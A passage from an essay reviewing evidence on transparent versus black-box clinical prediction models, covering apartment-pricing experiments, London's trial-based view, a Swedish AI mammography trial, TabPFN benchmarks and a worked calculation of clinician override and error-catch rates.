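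Apartment 12 returned, along with an even stranger apartment that squeezed one bedroom and three bathrooms into 350 square feet. This time the researchers measured whether people moved down from the model's price, not just how far they moved. These were the average estimates:

| | No warning, weights visible | No warning, weights hidden | Warning, weights visible | Warning, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
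| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the weights took about $70,000 off the price of each apartment, compared with about $180,000 for people who did not see them. With a warning, this difference disappeared for the larger apartment and fell from $110,000 to $50,000 for the smaller one. Both the remaining $50,000 and some of the fall could be due to chance, so the evidence that the warning removes the harm comes mainly from the larger apartment.

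The warning helped people who could not see the weights too. They had also been missing some of the problem.

The message identified the two facts that did not fit together, which revealed much of the answer. In a hospital, someone would have to know in advance which combinations were strange, or build a second program to detect them. Researchers have tested clinicians with other warnings and other ways of ordering the work, and those tests are more relevant to hospitals than this one.

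### Overload, anchoring and expected answers

One of the two explanations Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose is information overload, by which they mean distraction rather than a lack of working memory. A screen full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment itself, so people overlook the three bathrooms.

The other explanation is that people anchored on their own guess of the model's price. In the first two experiments, that guess stayed on the screen while they made their final estimate. People who could see the two weights could work out that the model would give about $1.5 million. Those who could not apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, which may have helped them by pulling their final estimate down.

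The fourth experiment comes closest to separating the two. It removed the guess, so no simulated price was on the screen, and people who saw the weights still corrected less. For apartment 12 and the two-input model, the gap was about $120,000 in the first experiment and $110,000 in the fourth. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the fourth experiment was shorter, but anchoring on a written guess can't be the main reason for the gap. People may still have worked out the price in their heads.

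Overload doesn't fit all the results either. Users of the eight-input model with visible weights saw the most numbers, so overload should have made them the worst at correcting the model's prediction for apartment 12. But in both of the first two experiments, people who saw only two weights corrected it less. There is other evidence for overload, because on ordinary apartments, people who saw eight weights were the worst at simulating the model, the least likely to follow it and the least accurate. However, the researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, and the differences in accuracy were small, at most about 1% of the average selling price in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

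A third possibility is that knowing the formula makes a wrong answer unsurprising. Someone who has read that each bathroom adds $350,000 can see where a price of $1.5 million came from, while someone who hasn't may wonder why such a small apartment is so expensive and look again. The warning would help here too, by prompting people to look again. But it would help under any explanation in which people overlook the layout, so its success is weak evidence about why they overlook it.

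The researchers recorded people's estimates and how confident they said they were, but not what they looked at or thought about. They say that interviews, or asking people to think aloud, could help explain the behaviour.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If too many numbers cause the harm, a hospital could hide the weights until someone asks for them, as the researchers suggest. Hiding them would not help a doctor who has memorised the score and finds its answer unsurprising. CURB65 is so short that overload seems unlikely, and familiarity seems a more likely problem.

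### Visible weights or few inputs

The researchers changed how they presented the model but kept its predictions the same. People using the same two-input model corrected its mistake better when its weights were hidden than when they were shown. The harm came from displaying the weights, so a hospital could avoid it by hiding them and still use a simple score.

The number of inputs may have a smaller, separate effect. In the second experiment, people with the two-input model corrected the prediction for apartment 12 slightly less than people with the eight-input model, even though the arrows on their screens showed that the two-input model ignored bedrooms. The number of inputs also made a difference in the third experiment, but the researchers judged the effect too weak to pursue in the fourth.

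Those arrows also limit what the experiments imply for Rudin's argument. She says people can allow for a missing factor if they can see that the model leaves it out. In these experiments, everyone could see which facts the model left out, whether or not they saw the weights. The results are therefore evidence against adding weights to a list of inputs, but they don't show that people would do as well without the list.

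The results also don't count against model review, because the researchers designed the strange apartments by reading the formula, where they could easily see that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They note that this analysis would be difficult if the formula were hidden. Yet seeing the same weights made participants less likely to correct the mistake. The researchers were looking for cases where the formula would fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another, which is closer to what a doctor with a queue of patients does.

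### What people read into a tree or a regression

People can also make mistakes by inferring more from a model than it shows. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 members of the public in the UK. Participants imagined a home health system that warned people of a high risk of chronic disease. About half used a logistic regression with seven inputs, such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and the others used a decision tree with three.

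Each participant saw four displays:

- the whole model, as an equation with its weights or as a diagram of the tree
- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's result would change if two of the inputs changed
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter a person's result

The displays were accurate because the researchers took them directly from models whose workings were fully known. Rudin's objection that explanations misrepresent the model therefore does not apply here, and any misunderstanding came from the reader.

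For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display contained the answer to only one of them. For example, a bar chart can show that a model relies heavily on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk. The correct response to a statement that higher values raise the risk is therefore "cannot infer", but many people assume the statement is true, perhaps because it sounds medically plausible.

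Participants judged 85% of the answerable statements correctly for the map and 68% for the bar chart, but only 50% for the whole model, which is not much better than the third they would have got right by guessing. They struggled to read a fully visible model even when it had only three or seven inputs.

They did much worse on statements that the displays did not give enough information to judge. The best result was 39%, for the statement about the smallest change. They did worst with the bar chart and the map, the displays they found easiest to understand. People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart or the whole model were more confident than people who realised they could not draw one.

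The decision tree misled participants somewhat more than the regression, although they understood the information that the two models did provide about equally well. For instance, participants tended to assume that the input used for the first split, at the top of the tree, was the most important, but an input used in splits further down can contribute more to the predictions. Xuan and colleagues conclude that models that look easy to understand may be easier to over-interpret.

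The participants saw only cases the model had classified correctly, so they never had to find a wrong prediction. The study therefore shows how a misunderstanding might start, but not how often it leads someone to accept a mistake. A doctor might make a similar error with CURB65 by assuming that blood oxygen matters little because it isn't on the card, although the card gives no reason to think so. The researchers did not test doctors or points scores.

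### How far the apartment results apply

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that other people, models and tasks may give different results. Their participants were lay people paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy. Doctors know far more about patients than most people know about Manhattan apartments, and they have stronger reasons to care about a mistake. They also have less time and many other things to attend to. Studies in which clinicians see wrong advice are a better guide to what doctors do.

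The task also differs from most clinical decisions. A participant could correct a price by any amount, and each dollar counted, whereas a doctor usually has to choose between a few actions. Raising the estimate of Ms Brandt's risk from 1% to 2% would correct it, but she would still go home. We therefore can't tell from the average shift in an estimate how many people would have changed a decision.

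A more serious limit is that the four experiments had thousands of participants but only three strange apartments. The researchers invented two of them, and all three had too many bathrooms, which made the model's price too high. Having so many participants makes the results for those apartments more certain, but we still can't tell whether people would respond in the same way to other mistakes.

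The experiments' results may not apply to models with obviously wrong weights, because no group was shown one. The experiments tested a sensible weight, $350,000 per bathroom, that failed on an apartment with an unusual combination of features. That kind of mistake is probably harder to notice from the weights. A weight that makes asthma protective in pneumonia looks wrong immediately, so seeing it might help even a busy doctor.

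Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues replicated their main finding, on apartment 12, with new participants in their second experiment and again in the fourth, in the groups that saw no warning. The second experiment did not replicate a smaller finding, that people were significantly more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one. The team has put its data and code online, so anyone can check the analysis.

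Independent repeats of the apartment experiments with new participants are hard to find. *(De)Noise* (2024) used the same price data in an experiment with 643 people, but it compared ways of getting people to review their own estimates and make them more consistent. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared a transparent model with a black box. The average error was 109 with the transparent model and 116 with the black box, a difference that was not statistically significant. This neither confirms nor contradicts the apartment result, because an average over all cases can hide what happens on the few where the model is badly wrong. Visible weights also made little difference to average accuracy on ordinary apartments in the first apartment experiment.

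*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a newer experiment, directly tests whether people can identify where a model fails. Participants predict bicycle rentals using a model that makes systematic errors, and the researchers compare different kinds of help with its explanations. Participants then choose, from six options, the range of an input in which they think the model makes a large error. The researchers score this answer separately from participants' understanding of the model and the accuracy of their own predictions. Someone could answer correctly and still accept a wrong prediction for a particular day, so the question tests something closer to model review than to a doctor's check of one patient.

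## The case for judging models by tested performance

Rudin disagrees with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues about what people notice when they can see inside a model. The philosopher Alex John London, who compares clinical models to drugs, argued in 2019 that hospitals can choose a model based on the results of careful trials without settling that question.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

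Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. Hatherley and colleagues, who take the other side, acknowledge that penicillin has a similar history.

London also describes cases where a convincing explanation led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the control group. A model whose weights all look medically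 sensible could mislead its reviewers in the same way.

Doctors' judgement is hard to inspect too. When they adapt a treatment for someone unlike the patients in the trials, they often can't say exactly what they based the decision on. London thinks a program's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than an expert's.

He wants hospitals to use each model only for tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would try the model on data from varied places and look for circumstances in which it fails. Researchers would then compare it with usual care in a trial measuring results that matter to patients, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after adopting it.

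When London warns of a "lethal prejudice", he objects only to choosing a less accurate model because it is simple, without evidence of a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. He would have no reason to reject a points score that did as well as a neural network in a trial. Hatherley and colleagues apply the phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy, which could also lead to deaths if doctors ignore or misuse the accurate model. But the trials London asks for would detect this, because if doctors ignored the model, their patients would do no better than the control group.

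### What a trial would have made of the asthma error

London blames the problem with Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model on the plan to use it for deciding who needed care. Nobody had tested it on that task, though the case looks like a clear example of reading a model's weights to find a problem that testing missed. Correcting the asthma weight doesn't solve the wider problem, because every patient's outcome depended partly on treatment that the data left out. London worries that people who can read a model's weights will be tempted to treat associations as causes and to use the model for decisions it can't support.

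He is right that accuracy on old records was the wrong test. A trial in which the model helped decide who went home would have tested the right decision. But researchers could have discovered the error only after sending asthma patients home, and they might have missed it if there were few such patients. To find it, the 1990s team needed only to read a rule and ask some doctors about it.

Trials are slow and expensive, and Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) write in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that developers discard most models before that stage, after explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible. They see no need to choose between explanations and trials. At least for the asthma error, reviewing the model before the trial would have been safer than relying on the trial to find it.

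### Trusting a program nobody can inspect

Most trials of drugs and devices come late, and a hospital may need some reason to trust a model before then. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, propose a theory called computational reliabilism. Doctors may trust a program's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow it. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They define reliability by comparison with luck:

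P(next results are trustworthy | the system is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the earlier results were right by luck)

Grote objects that this sets a low bar. If a lucky program chose the right dose for 50% of patients, one that chose correctly for 55% would satisfy the inequality, even though no hospital should use either.

The theory therefore depends on the evidence for reliability, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

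- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures with such programs
- the judgement of experts

Grote thinks the list covers the right things but is too vague to apply, because it gives no minimum standard for any of them.

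Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. By transparency they mean a second program that makes a black box interpretable, for instance by drawing a heat map. A doctor who trusts the heat map needs a reason to believe that it represents the black box correctly, but the second program is opaque too, so the doctor has the same problem. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to CURB65, which has no second program.

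### Explanations of a single prediction

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, researchers in medical AI, argued in 2021 that current methods of explaining models offer doctors a "false hope". Cinà and colleagues report their argument that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not decide whether to believe one prediction. Users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations are still useful for auditing and monitoring systems.

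Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mainly affects images, where a highlighted area, as with the mole, doesn't show which feature the network used. But if an explanation picks out body mass index and blood glucose from a patient's record, a doctor knows what both mean and can ask whether they are relevant. That helps when the factors are implausible, but it would not help Ms Brandt, because her age and blood pressure are sensible reasons for a low score.

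In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a similar criticism of explained black boxes but explicitly exempt interpretable models. Like Rudin, they doubt that such explanations show how a model really reached its prediction. They say the explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, and an explanation that only approximates the model may confuse investigators after an accident. With an interpretable model, investigators can examine the function that made the prediction.

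Babic and colleagues don't want regulators to require interpretable models everywhere. To detect irregular heart rhythms, they would choose a more accurate black-box network. They would choose an interpretable model when a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one. They argue that fairness entitles these patients to a procedure with clear reasons fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate. They don't claim that interpretable models would help doctors catch more mistakes.

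"Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care" argues that, for most devices, regulators should ask how a model performs "in the hands of its intended users" and require more clinical trials, at least where the risk is higher. When the paper was published, most medical AI devices in the US had reached the market without a clinical trial.

### A trial with 106,000 women

A large Swedish trial has since provided the kind of evidence this position requires. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening in 2021 and 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, researchers used an AI system to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and to help the radiologists detect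 cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because a better reading might have found many of them earlier. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

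The increase in detection is significant, but the results don't show how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis or whether fewer will die. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while about 82 and 93, respectively, appeared between screenings. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

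Still, this is much better evidence than a test on stored images, because it covers the radiologists' decisions as well as the program's output. If they wrongly followed or overrode the AI, the results include those mistakes. But because the results combine the two, we can't use the trial's overall rates to work out how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. The trial also didn't compare the system with an interpretable one, such as the mammography network by Barnett and colleagues.

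### Another hospital or a later year

A drug that works in a trial will often work elsewhere if the trial included similar patients. Grote argues that this is less true of clinical models. Another hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat different patients, so a model's performance can fall even if that hospital is in the same city. During development, one program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that the program could not grade.

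Models can also succeed for reasons that hold only in their original data. Grote cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, describe a well-known program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. The program could score perfectly on a test with similar photographs. They argue that explanations expose such faults, and that developers can then correct a program far more cheaply than a drug company can correct a drug.

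London recommends testing models in more places and deliberately looking for the conditions under which they fail. If a program identifies wolves by the snow around them, testing it on a photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the problem without anyone looking inside it. But someone has to think of that test, and an explanation that highlights the snow makes that much easier.

Seeing inside a model is less helpful when the conditions in which it is used change. Doctors in Thailand could discover that the lighting was bad without inspecting a neural network's weights. Grote himself says that changes in a hospital's patients can be hard to detect from the model, because the relevant information is outside it. A points score can also become outdated while every item on the card still looks sensible. Grote expects such changes to affect deep networks more, since they use so many inputs, but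 simple models need repeated testing too.

The same applies to the Swedish result. Enrolment ended in December 2022, more than three years before the results appeared, so a clinic that buys AI for mammography now may get different software from the version tested. A hospital that relies on the trial has to either assume or check that its radiologists, machines and patients are similar enough to those in the trial.

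### Failures hidden in an average

Grote also points out that good overall performance doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction for an individual. The invented chest infection score, for example, is well calibrated overall but badly wrong for Ms Brandt. Researchers running a trial would discover this only if they counted chemotherapy patients separately, so they would have to think of the missing item, just as someone reading the score would.

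Supporters of this position can reply that such counts work when someone makes them. Yoon and colleagues describe an algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, that was biased against Black patients. The algorithm was proprietary, but researchers discovered the bias from large amounts of detailed data. Yoon and colleagues say the work would have been much easier if the researchers could have seen how the algorithm reached its results. That is plausible, but the example also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault by testing a black box.

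In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues found that AI improved detection consistently across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). AI did not improve detection of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Even in a trial this large, researchers can answer such questions only for groups that are big enough and that they thought to examine.

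### Who answers for a mistake

A hospital that adopts a well-tested black box still expects its doctors to make the final decision. Grote complains that London leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the model. Yoon and colleagues ask whether it is fair to blame doctors when the model is wrong. They imagine a well-tested model that mistakes Covid-19 for a common cold, so a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. The doctor deserves more of the blame if they could see and understand the faulty reasoning, but if it was hidden, the developers and the people who tested the model deserve more.

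Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners, although few could explain how one works. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about drugs, which doctors prescribe because they trust the experts and regulators who examined the trials. Cinà and colleagues object that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because operators need some knowledge of how the machines work to prevent certain failures.

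The example by Yoon and colleagues assumes that a doctor who sees faulty reasoning will recognise it as faulty, but the apartment experiments give reason to doubt this. If showing doctors a model's weights makes them more answerable for its errors but no better at finding them, it mainly shifts blame onto the doctors.

Durán and Jongsma don't want doctors to follow even a reliable program blindly. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor might give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The prediction alone doesn't show which doctor is right. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma add that doctors must at least understand the quality of the input data and judge whether an output is reasonable. Their theory had seemed to make that judgment less important.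 It requires doctors to notice unreasonable answers, which people pricing apartment 12 did badly whether or not they could see the model's weights.

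## Does a simple model cost accuracy, and when does that matter?

The preference for simple models that London calls a "lethal prejudice" can cause deaths only if the simple model is less accurate than the complex one. With tables of a few clinical variables, the difference in accuracy is usually small and sometimes zero. With images, signals and free text, complex models are usually much more accurate.

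Most studies compare models by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who has the outcome than for a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Tables of patient data

For years, people who favoured simple models could cite *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which covered 71 studies. It compared logistic regression with methods such as neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. The median study had 1,250 patients and considered 19 inputs. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the 137 at high risk of bias, machine learning performed better, by roughly the difference between an AUC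 of 0.75 and one of 0.81. Poor study methods therefore seem to explain much of machine learning's apparent advantage.

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why regression does so well. Clinical tables tend to be small and full of errors and gaps. They also tend to have few inputs, most of which have a roughly straight-line relationship with the outcome. A flexible method easily fits the noise in such data as if it were a real pattern. In one study the paper cites, a random forest needed more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome per input as logistic regression.

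Recent reviews of single conditions disagree about whether simple models are less accurate. For complications after a heart attack, *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (2025) found that logistic regression did better on validation data, scoring 0.80 against 0.76 on a measure similar to the AUC. For leaks after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) found that machine learning did better, scoring 0.85 against 0.78, but it included only two machine-learning studies and the difference could be due to chance. Such reviews are weak evidence either way because they mostly compare models that different teams tested on different patients.

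Newer studies test all the models on the same patients, and they include tabular foundation models, which did not exist in 2019. These are large neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives it the records of patients whose outcomes are known, and it makes predictions for new patients without further training.

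*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN, logistic regression and eight other methods on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. The table shows four of them. The error counts are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity and the share of patients who had the condition.

| Condition and inputs | Patients | AUC, regression | AUC, TabPFN | Errors per 1,000, regression | Errors per 1,000, TabPFN |
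|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained stroke, heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 299 | 301 |
| Adenomyosis (a disorder of the womb), laboratory tests | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.901 | 194 | 189 |
| Unexplained stroke, laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.887 | 237 | 209 |
| Deep vein clots in intensive care, laboratory tests | 789 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 210 | 198 |

TabPFN did significantly better than logistic regression on seven of the eight datasets, so the 2019 finding of a tie on average no longer holds for the best complex models. But complexity alone did not make a model more accurate. TabNet, another neural network for tabular data, had an AUC of 0.35 on the stroke patients with laboratory tests, which is worse than guessing.

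A gap in AUC is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes. The gap was largest for deep vein clots, yet TabPFN made only 12 fewer errors per 1,000 patients than regression. At the cut-offs the researchers used, regression found 0.3% of the clots and TabPFN found 8%. A rule that declared every patient free of clots would also have made 210 errors per 1,000.

Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable verdict on TabPFN in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. They compared it with 12 older methods on 12 tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. This was a hard test because TabPFN was compared with whichever older method did best on each task. The study also gives little support to simple models, since the best older method was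 always a random forest or a boosting method, which adds up many small trees, and never logistic regression.

Foundation models may be more complicated than necessary. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half of the main processing layers in eight of these models with a single linear step. Across 171 datasets, this lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002. The shortened models run faster, but a doctor still could not interpret them.

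### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin's Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict almost equally well, could explain the ties. Suppose *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f*, and *f*\* is the best model of some broad type. A model belongs to the set if

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ

The number θ is how much extra error the developers will tolerate. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) looked for ways to show that the set of models within this tolerance contains a simple one before anyone searches for it.

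Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe models that predicted defaults from a lender's records, with 23 facts about each borrower. A neural network with eight layers had an AUC of 0.792, boosted trees 0.789 and logistic regression 0.801. A decision tree with only seven end points was about as accurate as the black boxes. The models also relied on different facts, and one fact that strongly affected the regression's predictions had no effect on those of another model that was just as good.

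The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as good as the best one. The proof that it contains simple models assumes that every complex model is within a distance δ of a simple one. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the set, the simple model within δ of the ball's centre must be in the set too. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models. A larger set has room for more balls.

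When outcomes are noisy, a larger share of models tends to perform about equally well. If chance plays a big part in who dies or recovers, a model's error varies a lot from one sample of patients to the next. Complex models then fit chance patterns in the training data and do badly on new patients. Developers who notice this problem switch to a simpler type of model, and a larger share of the models of that type perform about equally well. Death and readmission are noisy outcomes to predict months ahead, so Rudin and colleagues expect simple models to predict them well.

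### When the argument fails

The argument doesn't apply when a complicated rule determines the outcome exactly. Few models are then accurate, and there may be no simple one among them. Cannistraci and Vogt cut eight foundation models down to a single layer. For six of them, accuracy fell most, on average, on a puzzle dataset whose answers follow a logical rule.

It also fails if the available simple models are too crude to come close to the accuracy of good models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, considers ordinary logistic regression too simple for most healthcare problems because it forces risk to rise or fall in a straight line with age. She has the same objection to decision trees from CART, a 1984 method that doesn't search for the best tree. Her candidates are generalized additive models, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia,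 and computer-optimised trees and points scores.

This makes the recent comparisons hard to interpret. Rudin and colleagues use loan default as an example of a noisy problem, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the newest version of TabPFN had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets of loan defaults. Like the results from the Chinese hospital, this shows that plain regression can perform worse than a newer model, but not that every simple model would. Neither that hospital's study nor the one by Shaktah and colleagues included an additive model or an optimised score, so neither provides the fairest test of Rudin's claim against the best current models.

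The argument may also have become weaker. It relies on complex models overfitting small, noisy tables, which pushes developers towards simpler ones. A model already trained on millions of other tables is less prone to overfitting, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this prior training is why TabPFN does well with a few hundred patients. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. The 2026 results suggest that they now can, though the gains are often small.

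Even when the argument holds, it shows only that some simple model is about as accurate as the best one on average. With θ at two percentage points, a simple model in the Rashomon set could make 20 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the best one. Two models with the same error rate can also be wrong about different patients, so a hospital that switches to an equally accurate simple model may change who receives a wrong result.

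### Images, signals and long records

Rudin doesn't expect simple models to match neural networks on images or language. She says such problems have no noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That description fits detecting a tumour on a mammogram, which has a definite answer. It fits predicting whether a woman will develop cancer in the next five years less well, because the outcome depends partly on chance, even if the only input is an image.

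For images, probably no simple model comes close to the accuracy of a good complex one. Unlike age or blood pressure, the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing on its own, so a points score for pixels would be useless however noisy the outcome. The same applies to single readings from a heart tracing and, to a lesser extent, to single words in a doctor's notes. Hu and colleagues defend logistic regression for data in tables, but accept that machine learning is clearly superior for images and text.

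Rudin and colleagues (2024) would allow black boxes where models are "100% accurate", and give lesion detection in medical images as an example. Real screening is far from that accurate. Radiologists in the Swedish trial missed some cancers even with AI support, so mistakes are still a concern.

Interpretable models for images may not lose much accuracy if they don't have to be simple. Rudin's group reported in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that networks that compare an image with stored cases were as accurate as unrestricted networks. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz describe the accuracy of Barnett and colleagues' mammography network as close to the best. They also point out that nobody has proved that accuracy and interpretability must conflict.

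An interpretable model can be less accurate than a neural network on long hospital records. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation*, Simon, Trinkley and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which of 35,639 inpatients would develop a dangerous change in heart rhythm after taking certain drugs. The records contained 22,817 different diagnoses and medications. A neural network that used about 10,000 of them had an AUC of 0.776. The interpretable model, which sorted patients into four groups by their diagnoses and counted their high-risk drugs, had an AUC of 0.636.

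That is a large loss, but the interpretable model was very crude. Four groups can't preserve much of the information about a patient in thousands of codes. A score built from the 20 most useful codes might have done better, so a simple model may not have to lose this much accuracy.

### Combining the model's errors with the clinician's

A less accurate model can still lead to better decisions if clinicians correct more of its mistakes. Grote and Buchholz mention this possibility but doubt that experiments support it well enough. How much better clinicians would have to be depends on three rates:

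- *e* is the share of patients for whom the model is wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that clinicians catch and put right.
- *o* is the share of the model's correct outputs that clinicians wrongly override.

A final decision is wrong if the model makes an error that nobody corrects, or if the model is right and the clinician overrides it. The share of wrong final decisions is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

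Suppose a complex model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. Clinicians catch 30 of these errors and miss 70. They also override 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 wrong decisions and brings the total to 115. A simple model is wrong about 120 patients. The table compares it with the complex model, assuming clinicians always override 5% of correct outputs.

| Model | Model errors | Share caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong decisions |
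|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 100 | 30% | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Simple | 120 | 30% | 84 | 44 | 128 |
| Simple | 120 | 41% | 71 | 44 | 115 |
| Simple and transparent, fewer errors caught | 120 | 20% | 96 | 44 | 140 |
| Equally accurate and transparent, fewer errors caught | 100 | 20% | 80 | 45 | 125 |

The complex model leaves 115 − 44 = 71 errors uncorrected. For the simple model to match it, clinicians must catch at least 49 of its 120 errors, or about 41%. If seeing the weights instead lowers the share they catch to 20%, the simple model leads to 25 more wrong decisions than the complex one. The last row shows that transparency can do harm even when the simple model is just as accurate. These catch rates are illustrative, but researchers have measured real ones by giving clinicians wrong advice.

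The real gaps in accuracy vary too. For the stroke patients with laboratory tests, regression made 237 errors per 1,000 and TabPFN made 209. If clinicians caught 30% of TabPFN's errors and overrode 5% of correct outputs from either model, they would have to catch about 38% of the regression's errors to end up with as few errors. For the stroke patients with heart ultrasound, there was no gap in accuracy.

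Wrongful overrides deserve as much attention as missed errors. For the simple model in the table, catching one more percentage point of its errors prevents about one wrong decision per 1,000 patients. Lowering the wrongful override rate by one percentage point prevents almost nine, because the model is right far more often than it is wrong. If that rate fell from 5% to about 3.5%, the simple model would match the complex one even if doctors caught no more of its errors. That could happen if doctors trust a readable model more, as Hatherley and colleagues expect, but only if the extra trust doesn't also make them miss more errors. If transparency instead makes doctors more suspicious of every output and the rate rises to 6%, they would need to catch about 48% of the errors to match the complex model.

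### Unequal harms and other omissions

The formula counts every wrong decision as equally bad, although sending Ms Brandt home is much worse than admitting someone who would have recovered at home. In one dataset used by Wu and colleagues, 84% of the 340 patients had a dangerous fungal lung infection that can follow influenza. The published rates imply that logistic regression missed about 6 infections and raised 34 false alarms, while TabPFN missed about 8 and raised 31. Both made about 40 mistakes, so giving missed infections more weight would make logistic regression, the simpler model, the better choice. With so few patients, though, the difference of two missed infections may be due to chance.

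Hu and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which weighs missed cases against false alarms based on the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so one missed case counts as much as nine false alarms. With that weighting, the regression's mistakes add up to 88 and TabPFN's to 103.

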